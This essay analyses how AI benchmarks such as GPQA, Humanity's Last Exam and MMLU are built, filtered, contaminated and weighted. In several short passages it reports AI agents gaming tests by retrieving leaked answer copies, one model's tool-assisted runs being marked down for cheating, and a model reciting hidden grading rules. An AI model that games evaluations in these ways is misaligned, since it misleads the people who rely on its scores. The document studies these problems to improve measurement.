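The two benchmarks differ most in how their official answers were checked. In GPQA, two specialists tried to answer each question, and the writer lost money when they disagreed with the official answer. In Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a reviewer read the contributor's solution and judged whether it looked right. The organisers awarded HLE's prizes to questions they judged to be of high quality, but a contributor first had to write a question that the models failed, and a wrong official answer makes that easier. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely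 wrong*, the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse blames this incentive for many wrong answers in HLE.

HLE's approach had advantages. The benchmark covers more than a hundred subjects, and for many of its questions it would have been hard to find even one other person who could work out the answer. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which an outside specialist could not easily check in the literature.

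### What adversarial filtering does to a score

HLE's makers used models to filter questions because the leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) reports that the makers of SuperGLUE had a similar problem. They asked researchers for new tasks in 2019 but had to leave out most of them, because Google's BERT model already did as well on those tasks as a majority vote of human workers. A question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better, and removing it saves the cost of running it.

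But adversarial filtering changes what the score means. If a model always answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 500 and gets the other 100 right half the time, its expected score is 45%. Removing the questions it answers correctly on one run leaves the 500 it always fails and about 50 of the uncertain ones. On a second run, it should get about 25 of these 550 questions right, for a score of about 4.5%, even though the model is as capable as before and no question has become harder.

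A second model might also score 45% on the original 1,000 questions but have strengths and weaknesses unrelated to the first model's. It would still score about 45% on the filtered set. Real models have a lot in common, so the gap between filter models and others will be smaller than this, but the comparison still favors models that weren't used as filters.

The launch scores below come from Scale AI. The last column gives calibration error, where lower is better.

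| Model | Used as a filter | HLE score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (text questions only) | no | 13.4% | 80% |

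*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says that models' low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are "partially by design". The clearest example is GPT-4o, which scored 2.7%, while guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could earn up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored lower because the filter had removed most of the multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly.

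The filter models scored above zero mainly because models' answers vary between runs, so a model that fails a question when it is submitted may get it right later. The organisers could have repeated the test and removed more of these questions, but they chose to leave them in. They warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A rise from 3% to 5% could come from luckier guesses or a different mix of failures, with no gain in knowledge.

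Filtering can't fully explain the low scores on HLE. Grok 2, which played no part in the filtering, scored only 3.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after HLE, scored 7.8%, about the same as o1. If the questions had only been hard because of weaknesses specific to the six models used for filtering, both should have scored much higher. This evidence isn't fully independent, because models from different companies learn from similar text and fail in similar ways, but it suggests that most of the questions were hard for that whole generation of models.

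The filter is also partly responsible for the calibration figures. A model that is 80% confident on a set of questions and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated. If a filter keeps only the questions it got wrong, the model will still be 80% confident on those but almost always wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used as filters and still had high calibration errors, so overconfidence was a real problem too. GPT-5's error was 50% in 2025, still high but well below the launch figures.

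A benchmark's questions also depend on the weaknesses of the models used to filter them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that when people write questions to defeat certain models, they may concentrate on a few of those models' weaknesses and overrepresent rare cases. HLE's reviewer instructions hint at this problem, mentioning that models often got a question right after its mathematics was formatted better, and that turning an image into text often helped too. Some questions may therefore have passed the filter because 2024 models handled images or notation badly. A later model that handles them better would score higher on HLE even if it were no better at chemistry or classics.

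HLE leaves out questions that 2024 models could answer, even if they test something important. A newer model that had lost the ability to answer them would not lose any points for it.

HLE's launch scores of 3% to 13% were low partly because questions that the models answered correctly had already been removed. GPQA's questions were not selected for defeating GPT-4, so GPT-4's score of 39% was not lowered in this way. The gap between the two sets of scores is therefore a poor measure of how much harder HLE is.

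Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly after its launch. Within weeks, McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* that an OpenAI agent had scored 26%. The agent could search the web, so its score is not comparable with the closed-book scores above. Among the later models in the *Nature* paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. Some of this rise would be expected because the questions were filtered against earlier models, not these ones. The rest reflects better models, but the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

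### HLE has no human baseline

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier". However, unlike GPQA's makers, HLE's organisers did not have a group of specialists take the benchmark under test conditions, so there is no human percentage to compare with a model's 25%.

The closest thing to a human score for Humanity's Last Exam is an audit in which students from leading US universities fully solved samples of the questions to find errors. The organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each disputed answer until they agreed. The estimated expert disagreement rate for the public set was 15.4%. Subtracting this from 100% does not give a human score, because an exam candidate can't discuss the answer with the person who wrote the question.

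HLE reflects human ability in a weaker sense, since its nearly 1,000 contributors each claim to know the answers to the questions they wrote. But each contributor chose a subject they knew unusually well. A mathematician who wrote a question about abstract algebra might be unable to answer the ones about the hummingbird or the Hebrew verse. Any single person would probably score very low on the whole test, and a specialist might do poorly even on other people's questions in their own field.

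McKenna presents HLE as a way to determine when AI can answer questions on any topic better than a world-class expert. Nobody can determine that from a model's score without scores from such experts to compare it with. A baseline like GPQA's, with two specialists and three outsiders attempting each of HLE's 2,500 questions, would take 12,500 attempts. At GPQA's rate of about $220 per question, it would cost around $550,000, slightly more than HLE's prize pool.

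## Can the answers be looked up or remembered?

GPQA has "Google-proof" in its name, and HLE's rules required questions to be non-searchable. But a high score on either shows that a model worked out the answers only if three claims hold: a person can't find the answers quickly, a model with web search can't find them, and the model didn't meet them during training. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

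### What a person could find in 2023

GPQA's non-experts scored only 34% with full access to the web, which is good evidence that an educated outsider could not find most of the answers in half an hour of searching.

The answers to GPQA's questions may have been on the web even though non-experts with web access scored low. In 2023, a search engine returned a list of pages, and the searcher had to know which terms to type and then recognise the relevant passage. A specialist might have found the right page in minutes, and an outsider might have found it with a whole day to search.

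The non-experts also had to work without language models. People can now ask a model to do the searching and reading, or to answer the question itself. Since the best models get nearly all of GPQA Diamond right, an outsider can get most of the answers quickly, but would have to trust that the model is correct.

Web access makes little difference to models' GPQA scores. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. The agents' scores hardly changed when the researchers cut off the web. Han and colleagues favor the explanation that the models could already answer most of the questions without help, though answers that are hard to look up would produce the same result.

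### HLE's searchability audit

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states that internet retrieval can't answer HLE's questions quickly, which is a weaker claim than the word "non-searchable" suggests. According to Scale AI, the organisers checked this after the launch, using models instead of people.

The organisers tested models on the questions with and without search tools. If a model was right with search and wrong without it, they flagged the question as potentially searchable. People then checked each flagged question by hand and removed any whose answer was easy to find on the web. The organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool and finalised the public set in April 2025.

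The search models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with search, and Perplexity's Sonar models. Questions that all of them failed stayed in without human review, even if a more persistent agent would have found the answer online. A question also stayed in if the person checking it decided that the answer was on the web but not easy to find.

Search still helped a great deal after the audit. When Han and colleagues ran the Sonar agents on the finished set in May and June 2025, Sonar Deep Research, the agent built for long investigations, scored roughly three times as high with search as without it.

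The audit therefore supports only the claim that a quick search by an early-2025 model would not usually produce the answer. It provides little evidence about how agents in 2026 would do, since they can read many pages and combine what they find. Scale AI's page does not describe a repeat of the audit with newer agents.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers now often publish two HLE scores for a model, one from a closed-book run and one from a run with tools. The table shows four models with both scores. The Grok 4 scores are from 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* gives both of Anthropic's scores for that model, and a published summary of Anthropic's system card gives both for Claude Mythos Preview. The closed-book score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, which takes it from Anthropic's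 table, and the score with tools comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Closed-book | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of closed-book misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 63.8% | 4.8 | 12% |

Newer models gain fewer points from tools, but they have fewer wrong answers to correct. For three of the four models, the net gain equals about a sixth of the questions the model missed in the closed-book run. The smaller figure for Fable 5 may only reflect the mixed sources.

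The gain reflects more than looking things up. Claude Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also use up to 3 million tokens on a question, condensing its notes every 50,000 tokens. Code helps with long calculations that need no search, and more tokens help with anything that takes many steps. A tool-assisted score therefore depends on the model, the search engine, the other tools, the limit on how long the model may work and the list of websites the tester has blocked. The score is useful to someone who will use the model with similar tools, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

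Mixing the two kinds of score can also distort a comparison, or even reverse it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% on HLE with tools, and gives no closed-book figure beside it. That is 1.8 points below Fable 5's closed-book score of 59.0%, but in the same table Fable 5 leads by 6.6 points when both models use tools.

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed to test finding information, such as BrowseComp, instead of on HLE. HLE's makers tried to write questions that search would not answer, so a high score with search tools means either that the model reasoned well from what it found or that search could answer those questions after all, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

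### When the search finds the benchmark itself

A search agent may also find a copy of the question with its official answer. Han and colleagues at Scale AI called this search-time contamination. They tested three Perplexity agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They recorded every source the agents retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if one of the sources was a copy of it on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models.

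The agents retrieved such copies on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts, and about 1% of SimpleQA questions. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer to an HLE question, then found a different answer in a copy that a third party had uploaded and switched to it.

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. These questions are such a small part of HLE that a 15-point fall on them would lower the overall score by only about half a point. The researchers note that a one-point difference can still change which model ranks first.

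They then restricted the search in other ways to see where its benefits came from. Blocking Hugging Face for all questions lowered the agents' scores much less than removing search altogether. When limited to pages dated before HLE's release, the agents still scored well above their HLE results without search. Much of the useful material was therefore on the web before HLE existed, and using it is ordinary research. But scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Sonar Deep Research, so pages published after the release also helped. Some of these may have been copies of the benchmark or articles discussing particular questions. The date filter relied on information attached to each page, so it may have let in some newer pages.

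Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in 2025. Han and colleagues suspected that these companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, benchmark answers in those previews would be protected only until the tools can read them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face, using a language model to judge whether any page an agent had opened revealed the answer. Their main tests ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on medical questions, including 149 from HLE. The agent scored 15.4% on the HLE questions without search and 24.8% with it, a gain of 14 correct answers. It found explicit answers to three questions and got all three right, so such leaks account for at most 3 of the 14.

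Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a larger effect, of up to 4% on HLE. They appear to have calculated this by comparing the agent's overall score with its 20.8% on the questions for which its searches returned no benchmark-related link. Those questions may have been harder, and they also found that a link alone did not reliably help the agent, so the 4% is better treated as an upper limit.

Older questions are easier to find. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, which reuses Indian medical entrance exams, and to about 8% of the MMLU medical questions. But finding the answer raises a score only if the model would otherwise have been wrong. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so those pages can have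 added very little to its score.

Developers can reduce the problem in their own tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked known sources that discuss HLE. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had retrieved an answer from an HLE-specific source, and it marked confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's own tool-assisted score from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases of cheating. The small size of the correction is reassuring, but it covers only cases the check could recognise.

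### How questions enter training data

A model with web search turned off can still have learned the answers in training. Developers train models on large collections of web pages, and a benchmark can enter these collections as a dataset file, a copy in someone's code or a few examples printed in a paper. HLE's questions, unlike MMLU's, were new when the benchmark appeared, but most have been public since early 2025. HLE's makers list results for models released after that date separately, because the developers of those models had access to the questions.

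Developers can also raise a score without using any benchmark questions, by training a model on many similar questions or on the benchmark's answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from contamination. Such training can teach a model something useful, but the score may rise more than the model's ability on other tasks.

Contamination can greatly inflate scores. For *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on test questions. Under intensive training, accuracy rose by less than 2 points in one case and by nearly 79 in another. The models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, so a general check would not have revealed the training.

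However, contamination doesn't always raise a model's score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that between 1% and 47% were contaminated, depending on the benchmark. Contamination made models significantly more accurate on ARC and HellaSwag but had little effect on MMLU. Those models are now outdated, and newer, larger ones may memorize more of their training data.

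### Testing a model for contamination

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces in a model's behaviour. Benchmark makers can prepare for this by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of questions. Developers can then search their data for the string and leave out the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a file or page that contained it. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the string, and reproducing the string doesn't show that the model learned any answers.

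Testers can also check for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a question and asking for the rest. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Korean exam questions, tested three leading models this way, using the first 35% of each longer question together with its image. It found no strong evidence of memorisation, even when the models were also given the name and year of the exam as a hint. But the models often refused or didn't try to continue the text, and a model that doesn't recite a question may still remember its answer.

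*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* contains a stricter test, from November 2026, of four openly available base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer, and none of it had been in the prompt. The table shows the results for three of the benchmarks.

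| Base model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA (main set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 6.9% | 0.4% | 34.6% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited about 155 of GPQA's 448 questions and nearly 1,000 of MMLU's. After one MMLU algebra question, it wrote out the test's next three in order. It also reproduced a spelling mistake from a programming benchmark. This is hard to explain unless the test questions were in its training data.

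The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek and Hy3-preview each lost about 1.5 points or less. This correction can lower a score too much, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. It also misses any question that a model learned from but did not recite. Developers of the leading closed models don't release base versions, so outsiders can't run this test on those models.

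Finished models can show similar signs. The same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line. On 34 of the tasks, its list included marking rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 did this on six tasks.

Rewording the questions is another check, because a model that has memorised the original text may get the new version wrong even though the meaning is the same. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. A separate test found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of MMLU questions.

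These results are suggestive, but rewording can also make a question less precise, and in law a small change in wording can change the answer. Oddly, the paper ranks science and mathematics questions as the most contaminated and the humanities as the least, yet ethics had one of the two largest falls in score. The 72.5% figure measures how often models recognised something about a question, and doesn't measure how many marks they gained from it.

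Estimates for closed models also vary widely. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) puts contamination on a set of tax-law questions at about 30% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked directly whether a statement followed from the law, the models scored 85.7% and 94.9%, but Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and probably stronger. In another version of the test, models translated each case into a logic program that worked out the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.8% on this version, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had low contamination, scored 83.8%. Gemini's lower score here may mean that some of its success on the direct questions came from memory, though translating a case into a program is also a different skill.

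### New questions and held-out sets

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. GSM1k did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems, and Han and colleagues cite it as evidence of contamination in many model families. Making the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones is difficult.

OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-6 Astra with a cybersecurity test, because the model might have already learned about the old software flaws used in the test. On the original test, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a new version built from flaws from the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memory. Astra still scored well above Sol, which suggests that its improvement was real even if the original scores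 were too high.

Benchmark makers can avoid writing new questions later by setting some aside at the start as a held-out set. HLE's organisers did this, and they describe the private questions as equal in quality and difficulty to the public ones. If a model scored 55% on the public questions and 45% on the private ones, and chance could not explain the gap, the public questions had probably influenced its training. Similar scores on both would be good evidence against this. Keeping questions private protects them from leaks but does little to delay saturation.

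According to the 2026 *Nature* paper, HLE's private set exists to detect models that have adapted to the public questions. Results from the set have not yet publicly settled whether any models have done so. The paper's main results are all for the public set, and Scale AI states on its leaderboard page, last updated in August 2025, that it reports no results from the private set.

Without those results, readers have to judge how much of HLE's rise could come from memory. Closed-book scores rose from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Contamination could explain all of that rise only if Mythos Preview had memorised the answers to more than half of the benchmark. ERNIE's results on GPQA show that large-scale leakage happens. But the other three base models reproduced no complete GPQA questions, and two of the four lost less than 2 points on average when the researchers removed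 credit for leaked questions. Most of the rise on HLE is therefore probably real, but a lead of two or three points between models from different companies could easily come from differences in their training data.

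## Which subjects do the questions cover?

A model's score also depends on the subjects covered, and the three benchmarks have very different mixes. In the table below, the MMLU rows count subjects from the list that Hendrycks and colleagues published, and the other rows count questions. The GPQA Diamond figures come from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), and the HLE percentages come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The HLE question counts are estimates based on those rounded percentages.

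| Benchmark | Subject group | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 19 subjects | 33% |
| MMLU | Humanities | 13 subjects | 23% |
| MMLU | Social sciences | 12 subjects | 21% |
| MMLU | Other (7 medical, 4 business, 2 general) | 13 subjects | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry | 93 questions | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | Physics | 86 questions | 43% |
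| GPQA Diamond | Biology | 19 questions | 10% |
| HLE | Mathematics | about 1,025 questions | 41% |
| HLE | Biology and medicine | about 275 questions | 11% |
| HLE | Computer science and AI | about 250 questions | 10% |
| HLE | Physics | about 225 questions | 9% |
| HLE | Humanities and social science | about 225 questions | 9% |
| HLE | Other | about 225 questions | 9% |
| HLE | Chemistry | about 175 questions | 7% |
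| HLE | Engineering | about 100 questions | 4% |

About 82% of HLE's questions are in STEM, if medicine is included. The humanities and social sciences make up 25 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but HLE has only about 225 questions across these fields and GPQA has none. HLE's makers acknowledge this imbalance, which is partly deliberate. They emphasised very hard mathematics because they think the reasoning it requires is useful in many academic fields.

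Subject names can be misleading. MMLU's mathematics questions start with elementary word problems, whereas one published HLE question is about functors between infinity-categories, a topic few mathematicians study. MMLU's subject groups are also broader than their names suggest. The humanities group includes formal logic and professional law, so a model's humanities score depends partly on how well it answers law questions.

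### How the total is weighted

A benchmark's total is a weighted average of the subject scores, in which each subject's weight is its share of the questions:

total = (share 1 × score 1) + (share 2 × score 2) + …

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% on the 86 physics questions, 64.7% on the 93 chemistry questions and 69.2% on the 19 biology questions. Its published total of 77.3% matches the average of these scores weighted by the number of questions. Weighting the three subjects equally would give 75.6%.

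A subject's weight in a benchmark mostly reflects how many questions the makers could collect and keep, rather than how important the subject is. Hendrycks and colleagues put some subjects in MMLU's "Other" group because they couldn't find thousands of free questions on them. Filtering also changes the weights. For example, MMLU-Pro's makers removed a much larger share of the business questions than of the mathematics questions.

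MMLU's subjects have an average of 247 test questions. A subject with 100 questions counts for 0.7% of the overall score when testers average over questions, and for 1.8% when they average over subjects. Averaging over subjects stops the largest ones from dominating, but gives elementary mathematics the same weight as professional medicine. Neither method is likely to match the mix of questions a particular user asks.

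Changing the category weights can also reverse the ranking of two models, such as one that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at everything else and one that is equally good at all eight of HLE's categories.

| | Mathematics | Each of the other seven categories | Total with HLE's weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 40% | 54% | 44% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

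Model A scores about four points higher than model B with HLE's weights, because mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. If the eight categories count equally, mathematics makes up only 12.5% and model B leads by almost six points. Model A leads whenever mathematics is more than about 29% of the test. Someone who never asks about mathematics would do better with model B, although it has the lower HLE score.

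A high total can hide a very low score in a small subject. A model could get every biology question in GPQA Diamond wrong and still score 90.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so it missed about seven of the 198 questions. If all seven were in biology, its biology score would be only about 63%, whereas seven misses in chemistry would still leave its chemistry score at about 92%.

Such gaps between subjects used to be large. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that the reasoning models of early 2025 all did more than 25% better in physics than in biology or chemistry. They wrote longer reasoning for chemistry problems, but this didn't make them more accurate. The leading models' total scores are now too high for a gap of that size between physics and chemistry to be possible.

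Testers can run GPQA Diamond on physics, chemistry or biology alone, using a setting in the open-source code from Inspect Evals. But there are only 19 biology questions, so a single answer changes the biology score by about five percentage points.

### Reasoning and knowledge

A total can also combine different kinds of question within a subject. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, describes HLE as a test of both depth of reasoning, as in difficult mathematics, and breadth of knowledge. The full benchmark's total doesn't separate the two. HLE-Diamond, a refined version by the same makers, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, so testers can compare them. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these results in October:

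| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The two models tie on reasoning, so Claude Opus 5.5's four-point lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions. The size of the lead depends on the share of knowledge questions in the test. If they made up a fifth of it instead of half, the lead would be 1.6 points.

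GPT-3 had the opposite weakness in 2020, when it struggled most with MMLU's calculations. The reversal is partly due to progress in reasoning, but the questions are also different. HLE includes very obscure facts, like the one about the hummingbird, which a model can't work out by thinking for longer. A score of 58% on HLE-Diamond's knowledge questions therefore doesn't mean a model gets 42% of ordinary factual questions wrong.

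The gap between two models can also be wider on HLE-Diamond than on the full HLE. In Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61.4% on the full test and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 59.1%, a gap of 2.3 points. On HLE-Diamond they score 68% and 60%, a gap of 8 points. The new balance of questions may explain part of the increase, but HLE-Diamond also dropped many questions and has no multiple-choice items, so we can't tell from these totals how much.

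### Western and US knowledge in MMLU

Many MMLU questions come from American exams and depend on knowledge of the United States. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the test depends on knowledge of a particular place or culture. The researchers took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 people to label them. At least three people judged whether each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. The researchers classed a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of these people applied the same label, and 792 questions (28%) met that threshold.

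| Subject group | Questions sampled | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medical | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| STEM | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |

The 28% covers questions that require knowledge of any culture or region, although Singh and colleagues sometimes describe them as questions that require knowledge of Western cultures. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, 4% for South Asian culture and 1.1% for African cultures. Among the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States and 8% knowledge of the United Kingdom. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the region labels.

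The 28% is an average over subjects, because the researchers took the same number of questions from each. The share of all MMLU questions could be higher or lower, depending on how many questions the culturally sensitive subjects contain. Some classifications are also debatable. All 50 questions from Moral Scenarios counted as culturally sensitive because the instructions for that subject specify US moral standards, but the people labelling the questions disagreed more about this subject than about any other. Without Moral Scenarios, the 28% would fall to 26.5%.

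Questions about US history or law are reasonable in a test of those subjects, but they are a problem when developers translate MMLU and present the result as a measure of how well a model works in another language. A model tested in Hindi still has to answer questions about American government, and knowledge of India's government doesn't raise its score.

To see whether this affects rankings, Singh and colleagues tested 14 models in 42 languages. They ranked the models on all the sampled questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the rest. Most moved only one or two places.

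Culture may not explain all of that difference. The questions that are not culturally sensitive make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them should resemble the overall ranking. The two sets also differ in subject, with humanities and social sciences making up 82% of the culturally sensitive questions and 29% of the others. A model that is unusually good at history would therefore rank higher on the culturally sensitive set, even with no advantage over other models in knowledge of the West. The experiment shows that rankings depend on the mix of questions, but it can't fully separate the effect of culture from that of subject.

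The quality of the translation matters too. Singh and colleagues translated MMLU with Google Translate and asked speakers of some of the languages to check samples. The speakers edited 36.9% of the translations they saw. The researchers then compared scores on human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in three languages. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations in Yoruba.

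Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn languages such as Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles what they trained on. If so, a score on that test would exaggerate how well a model understands Yoruba as people write it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The original MMLU questions, however, still depend just as much on knowledge of the United States.

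HLE's contributors came from 50 countries, but its rules required them to write in clear English. Even a question about an ancient Palmyrene inscription comes with English instructions. HLE scores therefore can't show how well a model converses in Arabic or Korean. Artificial Analysis uses mainly English text in its overall index and tests other languages separately with a small version of Global MMLU. That version contains 200 culturally sensitive questions and 200 others in each language, and people wrote or corrected all the translations.

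### Abilities outside the subject lists

Some common uses of language models don't fall under any of these subjects. Artificial Analysis tests several of them separately:

| Ability | What MMLU, GPQA and HLE contain | Example of a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long documents | No long documents to search or summarise | GDP.pdf, with questions about long professional documents |
| Writing | Answers that are a letter or a short phrase | AA-Briefcase, in which models produce memos, presentations and spreadsheets |
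| Multi-step work with tools | No tasks that require using other software | AutomationBench-AA, with tasks in simulated business applications |
| Vision | No images in MMLU, and images in about 14% of HLE's questions | MMMU-Pro, with questions about images in 30 academic disciplines |

Even with a search engine, a model taking HLE only has to return a short answer, so HLE still doesn't test multi-step work such as updating a customer's record, sending the right email and leaving everything else unchanged.

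HLE's image questions test vision but also require expert knowledge, so the score doesn't show whether a model that got one wrong misread the picture or didn't know the subject. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

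Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so the 73% may not apply to everyday images. The result still suggests that basic visual mistakes have persisted longer than many text-based ones. HLE's total score would barely show these mistakes, since a model could get every image question wrong and still score 86%.

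## How many official answers are wrong, and how high can scores go?

A model that knew every subject on these tests would probably still score below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. The score it would get is called the noise ceiling. Estimating it requires knowing how many questions are faulty, and several groups have rechecked the questions to find out.

### MMLU-Redux

For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. The experts first checked whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct and whether it was the official answer. Where possible, they looked up the question's original source.

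More than 9% of the sampled questions failed one of these checks. The 6.49% estimate for the whole of MMLU is lower because it weights each subject by its number of questions, and the subjects with the highest error rates tend to be small.

In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had faults, and about a third had the wrong official answer. One of those wrong answers is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The answer key for a Formal Logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

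A good model doesn't lose a mark on every faulty question. If the official answer is wrong, it loses the mark. If two options are correct, it has an even chance of picking the official one. If the question is merely unclear, it may still pick the intended answer. The share of lost marks should therefore be smaller than the 6.49% of questions that are faulty.

Gema and colleagues also found that the errors change rankings. In Virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on all the questions and joint first on those without errors. But only 43 of the sampled Virology questions were error-free, and the best and worst of the ten models differed by about three correct answers on them. The errors can't explain some other changes, such as GPT-4's drop in Human Sexuality from 91% on all questions to 43% on the error-free ones. That drop would be possible only if more than 80% of the questions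 were faulty. The scores on all questions came from a separate run by Stanford's HELM project, so a difference between the two runs is a likelier cause.

In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the official answers. That would explain the result, but many law questions count as faulty only because they don't say which country's law applies. A model that applies US law would often get those right even if they weren't in its training data.

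*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid questions in MMLU's high-school mathematics section that an earlier revision had missed. It also includes grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Land and Bikel found that mistakes in MMLU-Pro's answer key reappeared in newer benchmarks built from its questions.

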